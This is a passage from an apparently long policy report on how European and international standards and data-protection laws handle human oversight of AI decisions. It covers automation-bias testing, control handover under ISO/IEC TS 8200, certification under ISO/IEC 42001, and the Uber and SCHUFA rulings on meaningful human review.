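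### Awareness of automation bias and testing for it

The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Article 14 mentions only awareness, so a real testing requirement would add considerably to it. The two clauses and the start of the next topic fit on one page, whereas the biometric clauses run over three pages. A short clause can still be strict, but one page leaves little room to specify who must take part in a test, what errors it must contain and how many missed errors count as a failure.

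AESIA describes a "forced error" mode as one way to test human oversight. The provider builds in a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before the system goes live and in training. In the pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In the aid example, the system proposes an amount that doesn't match a family's income and needs. The deployer then analyses the responses to judge how well its staff can oversee the system.

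This produces evidence about the reviewers themselves, which a training slide about automation bias does not. But AESIA restricts the mode to test environments, since a false dose on a live system could reach a patient, and a doctor who knows that the session is a test may check more carefully than on a busy ward. The guideline also sets no pass mark, so a deployer could record that half the doctors missed the error and still have followed the advice.

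In the risk-management draft, notes to the definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse explain that misuse can be unintentional and that foreseeable behaviour includes that of "all types of relevant users". This supports the argument that a provider must plan for caseworkers who approve files without reading them. However, the draft also describes the "state of the art", which providers must take into account, as generally accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. A provider could use that description to resist a newer and more demanding bias test.

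The next clauses cover training material and how to interpret the system's output. AESIA suggests giving each group an explanation suited to it. Officials would see how accurate the aid system's predictions have been and whether it treats similar families alike. A family whose application was rejected would learn why and what would have changed the result. Such explanations can also help oversight, because an applicant told that their income was too high may be the first to notice that the figure is wrong.

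### Disregarding, overriding, reversing and stopping

The draft has separate functional requirements for disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and bringing the system to a safe state. Article 14 names all four, mostly together, but they can require different engineering.

With the housing tool, a caseworker who disregards a recommendation decides from the file as if the tool had produced nothing. To override it, they replace "refuse" with "approve", and the software has to accept the change and pass it to the payment system. To reverse a refusal that has already taken effect, the office has to withdraw the letter and pay the missed support. It can do that only if its systems still hold the earlier data and can find every later step that relied on the refusal.

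Some outputs cannot be reversed. For example, a doctor can treat an insulin overdose but cannot take back the dose. If the draft's clause on reversal accounts for this, it ought to direct the provider back to advance approval or a hard limit on the dose.

The draft covers stopping a system in a clause headed "Safe state transition". AESIA wants every system, whatever its level of autonomy, to have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a plan for continuing the work without the system. A benefits office, for example, needs staff who can still process claims by hand. A patient who uses an insulin pump needs another way to get insulin, because otherwise switching off the pump would replace one danger with another.

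### Independence of the two biometric reviewers

The longest group of clauses after the three kinds of measure concerns remote biometric identification, where the Act requires two people to confirm a match separately. Its first heading, "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", suggests that the software would have to block a match until the review is complete, so compliance would not depend on an officer remembering the rule.

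The draft also has a clause on "manual reviewer independence mechanisms". It could require that each reviewer's conclusion be kept from the other, which the Act does not. An effective mechanism would show both people the same images, record each person's answer before revealing the other's, and avoid pairing an officer with their own superior. A weak one might only require two different logins. AESIA's guideline does not specify which kind is needed, since it calls only for a procedure that ensures separate verification by two people.

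The remaining biometric headings cover the review process and its interface, documentation, and the competence of the reviewers. The draft ends with general clauses on the instructions for use and the technical documentation.

### How the draft fits with risk and quality management

The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is meant to work with two others. prEN 18228 covers how a provider finds and evaluates risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and EN 18286 covers how the provider's organisation keeps its products in line with the Act. If a housing tool often rejects people with irregular incomes, the provider would identify and rate that risk under prEN 18228, then use the oversight standard to design the caseworker's part in controlling it. The provider's quality management system under EN 18286 should ensure that competent staff do this work, that they repeat it when the model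 changes, and that complaints from benefits offices reach them.

prEN 18228 treats some of the content of prEN 18229-1 as its own requirements, and cites that document as "Logging, transparency and human oversight". JTC 21 has since split that document up. In March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a record from the Serbian standards institute, listed a Part 3 on "Transparency and human oversight". By the time of the enquiry, Part 3 covered only human oversight, and the Part 1 listed in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covered only logging. The reference in prEN 18228 therefore no longer leads to the oversight requirements, and JTC 21 will have to correct it.

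prEN 18228 is also running late. It went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives a planned publication date of 30 March 2027, three months after the target set in the acceleration decision. An oversight standard published before it would depend on risk scenarios and acceptability criteria from a document that was still open to change.

For now, providers can gain a presumption of conformity only from EN 18286. The consumer organisation ANEC, quoted in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), says the standard also addresses human oversight. But EN 18286 deals with a provider's organisation and procedures. A software company that follows it can show that it has a process for designing oversight, but would still have to show separately that a caseworker using its housing tool can understand, override and reverse a refusal.

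## International standards and voluntary frameworks

Companies can find guidance on human oversight before the European standard is available. ISO and IEC, which write international technical standards, have jointly published relevant documents, and government agencies in the United States and Singapore have their own frameworks. The AI Act does not require companies to follow any of them. Of the documents below, only ISO/IEC 42001 has an established system of outside certification.

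### Handing control between person and machine

A reviewer can override a system only if its designers have provided a way to do it. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), better known as TS 8200, describes controllability as a "technical prerequisite of human oversight". Under the specification, a controllable system must show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions.

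TS 8200 breaks a handover into steps. A control point is a part of the interface where someone can apply a control, such as a switch. A controller "engages" control by taking over a set of control points and "disengages" by releasing them. A transfer of control is the change from one controller to another. If an operator at Yokkaichi takes the two valves back from the AI, the AI releases the valve settings, the operator takes them over, and the screen may ask the operator to confirm. The transfer is then complete, although nobody has moved a valve and the liquid may still be rising.

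A handover can work perfectly and still come too late, because the operator needs time to understand the problem. ISO/IEC TS 8200 counts time among the resources a transfer uses and advises designers to reduce uncertainty on both sides. The operator may not know what the AI did recently, such as adjusting a valve, and the AI may have no signal that the operator has taken over. TS 8200 uses the term "out of control state" for cases where no handover is possible because the system cannot receive or execute instructions. This can happen when a communications link fails, and a stop button that depends on the same link would then be useless.

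The controller in TS 8200 can be a human or "another external agent", such as a second program that limits the first, so a system could meet both conditions with nobody watching it. Control counts as effective if it uses the right control points, has acceptable side effects and works as intended. These criteria do not cover whether the controller made a good decision, so a caseworker who overrides a correct approval with a wrong refusal has still, in this sense, controlled the housing tool effectively.

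One example in TS 8200 fits badly with the AI Act. An AI system blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant will not repay. TS 8200 treats this as a failure to operate as specified, but not as an unsafe state. Yet it defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences, and the applicant did not want the loan blocked. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, oversight must also reduce risks to fundamental rights, so a provider of a credit or benefits tool could not rely on this example to decide which errors oversight should address.

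TS 8200 includes clauses on testing, with sample forms for recording the results. A supplier can run the tests itself. The results would show a buyer whether the override works, but not whether anyone will use it when they should.

### The draft guidance on human oversight

ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), the draft of a future standard numbered 42105, extends TS 8200 to the work of the people who oversee AI systems. It covers human control and monitoring throughout a system's life, in any type of organisation. A 12-week ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025, and DIN took German comments on it until 16 February 2026. DIN's project record still listed it as a draft in May, and no final edition appears to have come out by early December. The draft is on sale, but the free catalogue entries give only its scope.

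The finished document will offer guidance, so a company could depart from it without failing a requirement. The European draft, prEN 18229-3, contains both guidance and requirements, according to the scope BSI published.

Guidance can still influence how assessors work. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) names ISO/IEC 42105 among the documents intended to guide compliance testing, and describes two forms that testing could take. An assessor could use a checklist to confirm that someone has told the reviewer about overtrust and that there is a stop button, or could watch reviewers at work and record which errors they catch. Observation costs far more, so a company with a choice will probably prefer the checklist unless the guidance encourages observation.

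### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, *Artificial intelligence* (2023), applies to an organisation rather than to a particular AI system. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. To do this, the organisation works from an annex of 38 controls, which *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes as falling under nine objectives.

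These controls cover human oversight, among other subjects, according to Standards Australia's introduction, *Spotlight on*. The organisation must also define objectives and processes for responsible use, as IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains. A passage of the accompanying guidance, reproduced by the consultancy AvISO, includes "roles related to human oversight" among the staff an organisation may need. The passage does not set a number of reviewers or limit their caseload. Teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh point out that the guidance consists mostly of "should" statements and that the controls leave many details open.

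An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in its statement of applicability. This flexibility is reasonable in a standard that has to suit both a hospital and a firm that uses AI to sort its invoices, but it also means two certified companies can have very different oversight arrangements.

The standard gives an auditor some basis for asking whether reviewers catch errors. It requires organisations to plan how to evaluate the actions they take to address risks, and according to a note in the ISO/IEC text, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". If a benefits office relies on its caseworkers to stop wrongful refusals, the auditor could ask how the office knows that they do. The office might produce the results of a test with planted errors, or attendance records from a training course. Either could pass, because the standard defines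 effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. An office that planned to train 40 caseworkers could therefore cite training all 40 as evidence of effectiveness.

### Who audits the organisation

Certification is voluntary. Ireland's standards authority, NSAI, certifies organisations in two stages, starting with a review of the organisation's documents, the scope of its system and its management's commitment. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, a certificate typically lasts three years, with annual audits in between.

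Certifiers must also follow a standard. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), bars them from advising their certification clients on AI management or doing those clients' internal audits. This prevents a certifier from designing a company's oversight process and then approving its own work. Each auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years, and with AI systems for at least one. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the UK, check the certifiers. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* describes BSI as the first certifier UKAS accredited for that standard.

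An audit team must also collectively know ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), which has a section on automation bias, so at least one auditor should recognise the problem. But ISO/IEC 42006 does not list experience in testing human performance among the skills the team needs. A fully qualified team could therefore have nobody who has ever measured how often people miss a wrong recommendation.

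### What a certificate proves

If the supplier of the housing tool includes a 42001 certificate in its bid to the city, the certificate is evidence that the supplier has a documented, externally audited process for managing AI risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that certification is not evidence that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. The certifier ERM CVS similarly warns customers in *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System* that certification "does not guarantee specific AI performance outcomes".

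The city should first check what the certificate covers. The certified organisation can be a single department of a larger one, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, so the team that built the housing tool may fall outside it. The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. The city can ask for that document to check whether the supplier left out any controls relevant to oversight. Under the ISO/IEC rules for certifiers, the certificate must carry a notice that it does not authorise labelling products, which should stop the supplier from advertising the housing tool itself as certified.

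Even a certificate with the right scope would cover only the supplier's staff. The caseworkers who read the recommendations work for the city, so the city would need its own certificate for an auditor to look at how it trains and supports them. Even then, the audit would not have to test how many wrong refusals the caseworkers notice.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not cover the safety or security of an AI system that controls machinery, according to *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which proposes a separate technical diagnosis alongside the audit. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts 42001 with an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, a detailed questionnaire for assessing a single system step by step. A buyer concerned about one system would learn more from the questionnaire than from a 42001 certificate.

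The certificate still has some value, because a supplier with named responsibilities and a working complaints process is more likely to find out that caseworkers in three cities have reported the same fault. It is hard to tell so far whether certified companies have better oversight, because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025 and *LAAF* (2026) describes the evidence on adoption as thin.

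CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026 without changing the text, so its full name now begins with "EN". This could cause some confusion, because it is still not a harmonised standard and gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, takes a different approach. Its voluntary framework lists outcomes that an organisation should reach, grouped under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Several concern oversight directly:

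- Govern 3.2: policies define and differentiate people's roles in working with AI systems and overseeing them
- Map 2.2: documents describe the limits of the system's knowledge and how people may use and oversee its output
- Map 3.4: the organisation defines, assesses and documents processes for operators' proficiency
- Map 3.5: the organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight

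A benefits office that followed Govern 3.2 of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework would have to decide whether a caseworker approves every recommendation from its AI tool or checks a sample, and who makes the final decision when a caseworker and a manager disagree. If it also followed Map 2.2, it would warn caseworkers in writing that the tool handles irregular incomes poorly.

"Assesses" is the most demanding word in the list, but in both Map 3.4 and Map 3.5 the organisation assesses only a process. An office could review its training programme every year, find it well organised, and never test a caseworker. Measure 1.2 is more useful here because it calls for regular assessment of whether existing controls are effective, including reports of errors. If the office counts human review as a control, it probably can't assess that control without finding out what the reviewers miss.

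Measure 3.3 offers one source of evidence, because it calls for the organisation to give affected people ways to report problems and appeal, and to use that feedback in its metrics. Suppose applicants appeal against 200 refusals and win 60 of the appeals. The office can then check what the caseworkers did with each of the 60 overturned files. That figure is only a minimum for wrongful refusals, since many people with a good case never appeal, and it does not cover wrongful approvals.

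NIST has also matched its outcomes to a final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For Map 3.5, it lists 42001's provisions on development processes, technical documentation and information for users. A supplier could satisfy all of these before any caseworker uses the tool. The matching will save some paperwork for companies that use both frameworks, but it adds no check on the reviewers.

An appendix to the framework covers human-AI interaction and treats much of it as a subject for further research. It warns that in some tasks, such as perceptual judgements, an AI system can amplify human biases and lead to more biased decisions than the person or the system would make alone. It also says a well-organised team of people and AI can do better than either alone. This is a more cautious view of human review than the framework's outcomes suggest, and it is a good reason to test a particular arrangement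 before relying on it. NIST's 2024 generative AI profile, a companion to the framework, lists automation bias and over-reliance among the risks.

No outside body has to verify any of this. Measure 1.3 calls for assessments by independent assessors, internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, or both, but the organisation chooses who carries them out.

### Singapore's framework for AI agents

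Approval in advance is harder to arrange for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision. An agent that handles housing support might look up an applicant's income, update the file, write to the landlord and send a payment. If a caseworker had to approve every step, the agent would save little time, and the caseworker would soon be approving requests without checking them.

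Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to set checkpoints where the agent must wait for human approval, especially before actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse. In the housing example, the agent could look up income on its own but would need a person's approval to make the payment. In Baum and Laux's terms, the framework puts gates at a few important steps and relies on monitoring for the rest.

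The framework identifies automation bias as a threat to this arrangement, particularly when an agent has been reliable in the past. It recommends training people to recognise common failures and regularly auditing whether their oversight works. The framework is voluntary, and organisations conduct or arrange the audits themselves.

Choosing the checkpoints is the difficult part. A small step can cause a serious error later. For example, if the agent copies the wrong income into the file, the caseworker may approve a payment that looks correct. The approval screen would have to show where the income figure came from.

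### How voluntary texts gain force

A voluntary standard or framework becomes binding on a supplier when a customer writes it into a contract. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists procurement among the uses of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If a city's contract required the certificate and the supplier lost it, the city could use whatever remedies the contract provides without involving a regulator. But a city concerned about wrongful refusals would get more from a clause requiring a trial with planted errors before it accepts the AI tool. The trial would measure how well the city's own caseworkers catch errors on the screens they actually use, which no audit of the supplier can do.

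Legislators can also give companies a legal reason to follow a voluntary framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The Act is aimed largely at intentional misuse, so the defence has little to do with human reviewers who miss errors.

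Courts may consider voluntary standards and frameworks when deciding whether someone took reasonable care. Following a recognised framework helps a defendant, but common practice is not conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry had not fitted them. By the same reasoning, a hospital could follow every common practice on AI oversight and still be negligent if it ignored a cheap and obvious precaution. A hospital that adopted a framework but neglected its own written procedures might be in a worse position, because a claimant could use those procedures as evidence that the hospital knew what it should do.

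| Framework | Guidance or requirement? | Who verifies it? | Does it name automation bias? | Does it ask for reviewers' performance to be measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Voluntary specification for controllable systems | The organisation, through its own tests | Not among its definitions | Its tests concern the system's controls |
| ISO/IEC 42105 (draft) | Guidance | No certification scheme | Text not public | Text not public |
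| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for organisations that adopt it | Accredited certifiers, if the organisation wants a certificate | Not among its definitions, but audit teams must know a report that covers it | Only indirectly, through evaluation of the organisation's own controls |
| NIST framework | Voluntary outcomes | The organisation or assessors it chooses | Not in the outcomes on oversight; the generative AI profile names it | It asks for assessment of oversight processes and controls, with no set test of reviewers |
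| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Guidance | The organisation | Yes | It recommends regular audits of whether oversight works |

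## When human involvement counts under other laws

The AI Act requires a reviewer when a system is high-risk. Under several other laws, how much of a decision a human really made can determine whether the law applies at all, whether the affected person can demand an explanation, or whether a company has given that person the required review.

Courts, regulators and legislators look for up to four things in human review: the reviewer has authority to change the result, can interpret the system's output, has access to other information, and actually analyses the case. A benefits caseworker who has authority to overrule the housing tool but sees only the word "refuse" lacks the information to judge whether the refusal is right.

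### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. Although the article is worded as a right, the Court of Justice of the EU treated it as a prohibition in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

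Despite the prohibition, a company may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Human involvement before a decision may therefore take it outside Article 22 altogether, whereas human intervention afterwards is a safeguard for a decision that the article covers.

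Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, last revised in 2018, one click by an employee is not enough to take a decision outside that article. According to Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, the guidelines require more than symbolic involvement, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, that person should also consider all the relevant data, and a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, for example by having an employee routinely apply automatically generated profiles to people without any real influence on the result.

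### The Uber drivers' case

The most thorough court test of these ideas concerns four Uber drivers who lost their accounts over alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the appeal, Uber told one driver which behaviour had led to the deactivation and gave the other three no details. It told all four that the decision was final.

Uber said that its software had only flagged signs of fraud, using dozens of rules, and that a specialist risk team had then investigated. Under internal protocols, the team had to look at facts beyond the software's signal, and two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. On paper, these reviewers had authority, other information and a duty to analyse it. According to the law firm De Clercq, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in 2021 as evidence of "meaningful human intervention".

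On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown that its risk team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, the team was in Kraków, and the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

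The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had held an interview with the driver before the deactivation, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. An interview is modest evidence, since an employee can listen to a driver and still confirm what the software proposed. But it gave Uber a source of information that the software did not have, and it left a record that a court could examine.

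Both courts heard much the same description of the process, but the appeal court wanted evidence that people had followed it in these cases, which a protocol cannot provide. Uber's requirement that two employees agree did not help its case either, which is a warning for anyone relying on the AI Act's two-person check for biometric matches. A benefits office in Uber's position would need to show which documents its caseworkers opened and give examples of recommendations they had rejected.

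Because the three decisions were fully automated, the drivers were also entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind them. Uber argued that disclosure would expose its anti-fraud methods, but the court found that trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. Uber then failed to comply for two drivers. By October 2023 it owed €584,000 in penalties, which had built up at €4,000 a day, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023).

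### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice's judgment of 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called *SCHUFA*, deals with a process split between two companies, whereas everything in the Uber case happened inside one.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics. OQ asked the agency for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts. The data protection commissioner of Hesse declined to act against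 SCHUFA, and OQ took the commissioner to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The Court of Justice applied three conditions: there had to be a decision, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects. It held that "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. The Wiesbaden court had found that its effects were significant, because an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice therefore held that the score itself is the decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

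The court worried that OQ might not learn from either company how her score was calculated. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation of an automated decision. The bank might owe her one, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court's Advocate General, who gives a non-binding opinion before judgment, had reasoned similarly. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), he regarded the bank's step as purely formal when the score had effectively settled the matter.

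The agency that produced the score may therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a loan officer at the bank signs off on the decision. If so, the agency needs one of the article's exceptions, such as a national law with suitable safeguards. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the law regulated how companies used scores and not how agencies produced them.

The judgment leaves open what counts as "strongly". A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders did. A lender that refuses 99% of applicants with low scores is an easy case, but one that refuses 70% after looking at their bank statements is harder. The rate of agreement is also an imperfect guide, because a careful reviewer will nearly always agree with a very accurate tool.

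It is also uncertain whether the same reasoning applies within a single organisation. If caseworkers follow almost every recommendation from the housing tool, the recommendation seems to determine the outcome just as OQ's score did. But the Court of Justice stressed that three parties were involved and that splitting the process between them created a gap in protection. That concern is weaker for a benefits office that controls both the tool and the final decision, because it can supply the explanation itself. It would probably be more useful there to ask what the reviewers actually did, as the Amsterdam court did.

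In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, another credit case, that a company must explain concisely and intelligibly which personal data it used and how. Providing a complex formula does not satisfy this duty.

### The 2026 fine and the attempt to rewrite Article 22

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French regulator CNIL, the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and when it blocked or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The authority also faulted Uber for not adequately informing the drivers, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating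 driver suspensions* (2026). Uber is appealing. It says that people are involved in such decisions today and that drivers can challenge a deactivation.

The size of the fine will get companies' attention, but on the reported facts the case was easier than the one in 2023. The regulator found no human reviewer at all, so it did not have to decide how much a reviewer must do. Temporary blocks also make it hard to require human approval of every decision in advance, because a company may need to act within seconds when a stolen account is taking rides. Article 22 could still allow such a block under one of its exceptions, with prompt human review afterwards.

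In another case, a collective action in the Netherlands, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software chooses which driver to offer a ride to and sets the driver's pay for it. Uber makes these decisions too often for employees to examine each one, so a win for the foundation could force Uber to rely on an exception or change how the system works.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a wider package, which lawmakers then handled separately from the AI Act amendments, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains. Under the proposal, a company could treat full automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's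 *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of member states' first compromise text left the change out, so they seem to have shared some of these concerns. No amendment to Article 22 appears to have become law by early December 2026.

### Newer laws outside the EU

The newer laws differ in what triggers them. The UK and California rules, like the GDPR, apply to decisions made without real human involvement. In Colorado and the US federal government, the trigger depends on the influence of the AI output, and in South Korea it depends on the field in which a system is used and the harm it could do.

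| Law | Status in early December 2026 | When its rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D, added by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | In force since February 2026 | A significant decision has no "meaningful human involvement" |
| California's regulations on automated decision-making technology | In force since January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these duties | Technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in a significant decision |
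| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Enacted; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | An output "materially influences" a consequential decision |
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Issued in April 2025; agencies had until April 2026 to apply its minimum practices | An AI output is a principal basis for a government decision with significant effects |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines | A system in a listed field could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights |

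Colorado's law replaced a broader AI act that the state had passed in 2024 but never put into effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), a legal challenge by the AI company xAI may delay the new law's effective date.

The UK has gone furthest in relaxing the European model. It now generally allows companies to automate significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them comment on them, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

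### What the laws expect of a reviewer

Authority is the easiest quality to put in writing. California requires that the person can make or change the decision based on their own analysis. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), "meaningful human review" must come from someone who can approve, modify or override the decision. But a caseworker can have this authority on paper even if their manager discourages every override. The consultant Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, proposes testing whether reviewers depart from the system often enough to prove they can. This test is sensible as a warning sign but would be a bad target, because caseworkers with an override quota would start changing correct decisions.

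Competence requires knowledge of the specific tool as well as general training. A caseworker who sees a risk score of 62 needs to know whether the scale runs to 70 or 100, what the tool predicts, and which applicants it often misjudges. California requires the person to know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. Colorado requires training and enough information to understand the tool's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data it uses and the main factors behind the output. The developer must give deployers instructions for human review where applicable, but does not have to reveal source code or other trade secrets. The US memorandum requires agencies to train and assess the people who operate high-impact AI.

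Information beyond the tool's output can give the reviewer a reason to disagree with it. Colorado requires the reviewer to consider "relevant, available primary evidence", such as an applicant's payslips, and California requires the reviewer to look at any other information relevant to the decision. If a caseworker reads only the tool's summary of the payslips, an error in the summary can distort the recommendation and mislead the caseworker checking it. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgement alongside a system from people who do their thinking through the system. A caseworker who has to sign every decision provides a separate check only by reading the payslips independently.

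The hardest thing to prove is that the reviewer actually analysed the output. California requires the reviewer to "review and analyze" the output and the other information. The UK statute does not list what a reviewer must do, but anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations that settle the question for particular kinds of case. Colorado comes closest to naming automation bias, since it requires a reviewer who "does not default to the system output". How often a reviewer agrees with the system cannot alone prove that they meet this standard. Records of how long each review took and which documents the reviewer opened would be better evidence.

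South Korea's Act sets no comparable test in its main text. It requires operators of high-impact AI to arrange human management and supervision but specifies little about how effective that supervision must be.

### The incentive to add a token reviewer

If a rule doesn't apply to decisions that involve a human, a company can gain by adding a reviewer who changes nothing. A lender might use software to decide 100,000 applications a year. An employee who clicked "confirm" every five seconds would get through them in about 139 hours, less than a month of full-time work. Reviewing each one properly for ten minutes would take almost 16,700 hours, or about ten full-time employees. If both arrangements freed the lender from Article 22, it would have a strong financial reason to choose the quick confirmations.

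The applicants would lose protection from automation and also the GDPR's right to meaningful information about a decision's logic, which the Amsterdam court held covers only fully automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this reading because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and notes that Austria's data protection authority took a broader view in 2020. The final AI Act partly fills the gap with a right to an explanation of decisions based on many high-risk systems. Where that right does not apply, applicants can still lose their right to an explanation if a reviewer's involvement is just enough to pass the test.

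Under the GDPR guidelines, the UK statute and California's regulations, sham review does not count as human involvement. This safeguard works only if somebody checks how the review was done. A regulator can demand records, but an applicant usually sees just a refusal letter with a person's name on it and cannot tell whether that person spent only five seconds on the file. The Amsterdam ruling helps because the company is expected to substantiate its claim of human involvement, though the drivers first had to bring a case.

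In California, companies have more to gain from involving people in decisions than they do in Colorado. An earlier draft of California's regulations also covered technology that substantially facilitated human decisions. The final version excludes technology when human involvement meets the regulations' conditions, so a lender whose employees meet them avoids the notice, opt-out and access duties for that technology. Colorado's law covers a score that affects a loan decision and is more than a trivial factor in it, even if a conscientious employee makes the final choice. Under the US memorandum, an AI use can likewise count as high-impact with or without human oversight, although an agency could still argue that its official's judgement, not the AI's output, was the principal basis for the decision.

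Colorado exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for human review without producing a score, recommendation or other influential inference. This could give suppliers an incentive to replace a "high risk" label with a summary that puts three missed payments in the first line. The state's attorney general may find it difficult to decide whether that summary contains an inference. The National Law Review explains that the attorney general alone enforces the law and must in some circumstances give companies 60 days to correct a violation.

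Cost can also limit the right to human review in Colorado. Someone who receives an adverse decision can request meaningful review and reconsideration, but the company has to provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender with thousands of small loans could argue that spending ten minutes reviewing each complaint is too expensive. The attorney general must adopt rules on this part of the law by 1 January 2027, and those rules could make that argument easier or harder.

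A legal system could instead require that a person always decide. An Italian administrative court came close to this in 2019, after software had assigned thousands of teachers to the wrong posts. Biber quotes the court's view that automation may play only "a merely auxiliary and instrumental role" in administrative decisions. This rules out full automation, but an official could still sign whatever the tool produces. Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argues that oversight rules can lend legitimacy to flawed tools.

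For some decisions, an openly automated process with a good appeal may protect people better than having a person sign off on every file. If 2,000 of the lender's 100,000 applicants contested their result, reviewing each case for ten minutes would take 333 hours, and the reviewers would have the applicants' objections to work from. Since some wrongly refused applicants would not appeal, the lender would also need to explain its refusals clearly and check a sample of the uncontested ones.

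## Machinery and robots

An AI system that protects people from a machine may have a fraction of a second to act, which leaves no time for human review. Suppose a factory uses a robot arm to stack boxes on pallets. Cameras film the floor around the arm, an AI model checks the images for people, and the system stops the arm if someone comes too close. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French organisation for occupational risks, gives a vision system like this as an example of AI to which both the EU's AI Act and its Machinery Regulation could have applied.

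### The move from Section A to Section B

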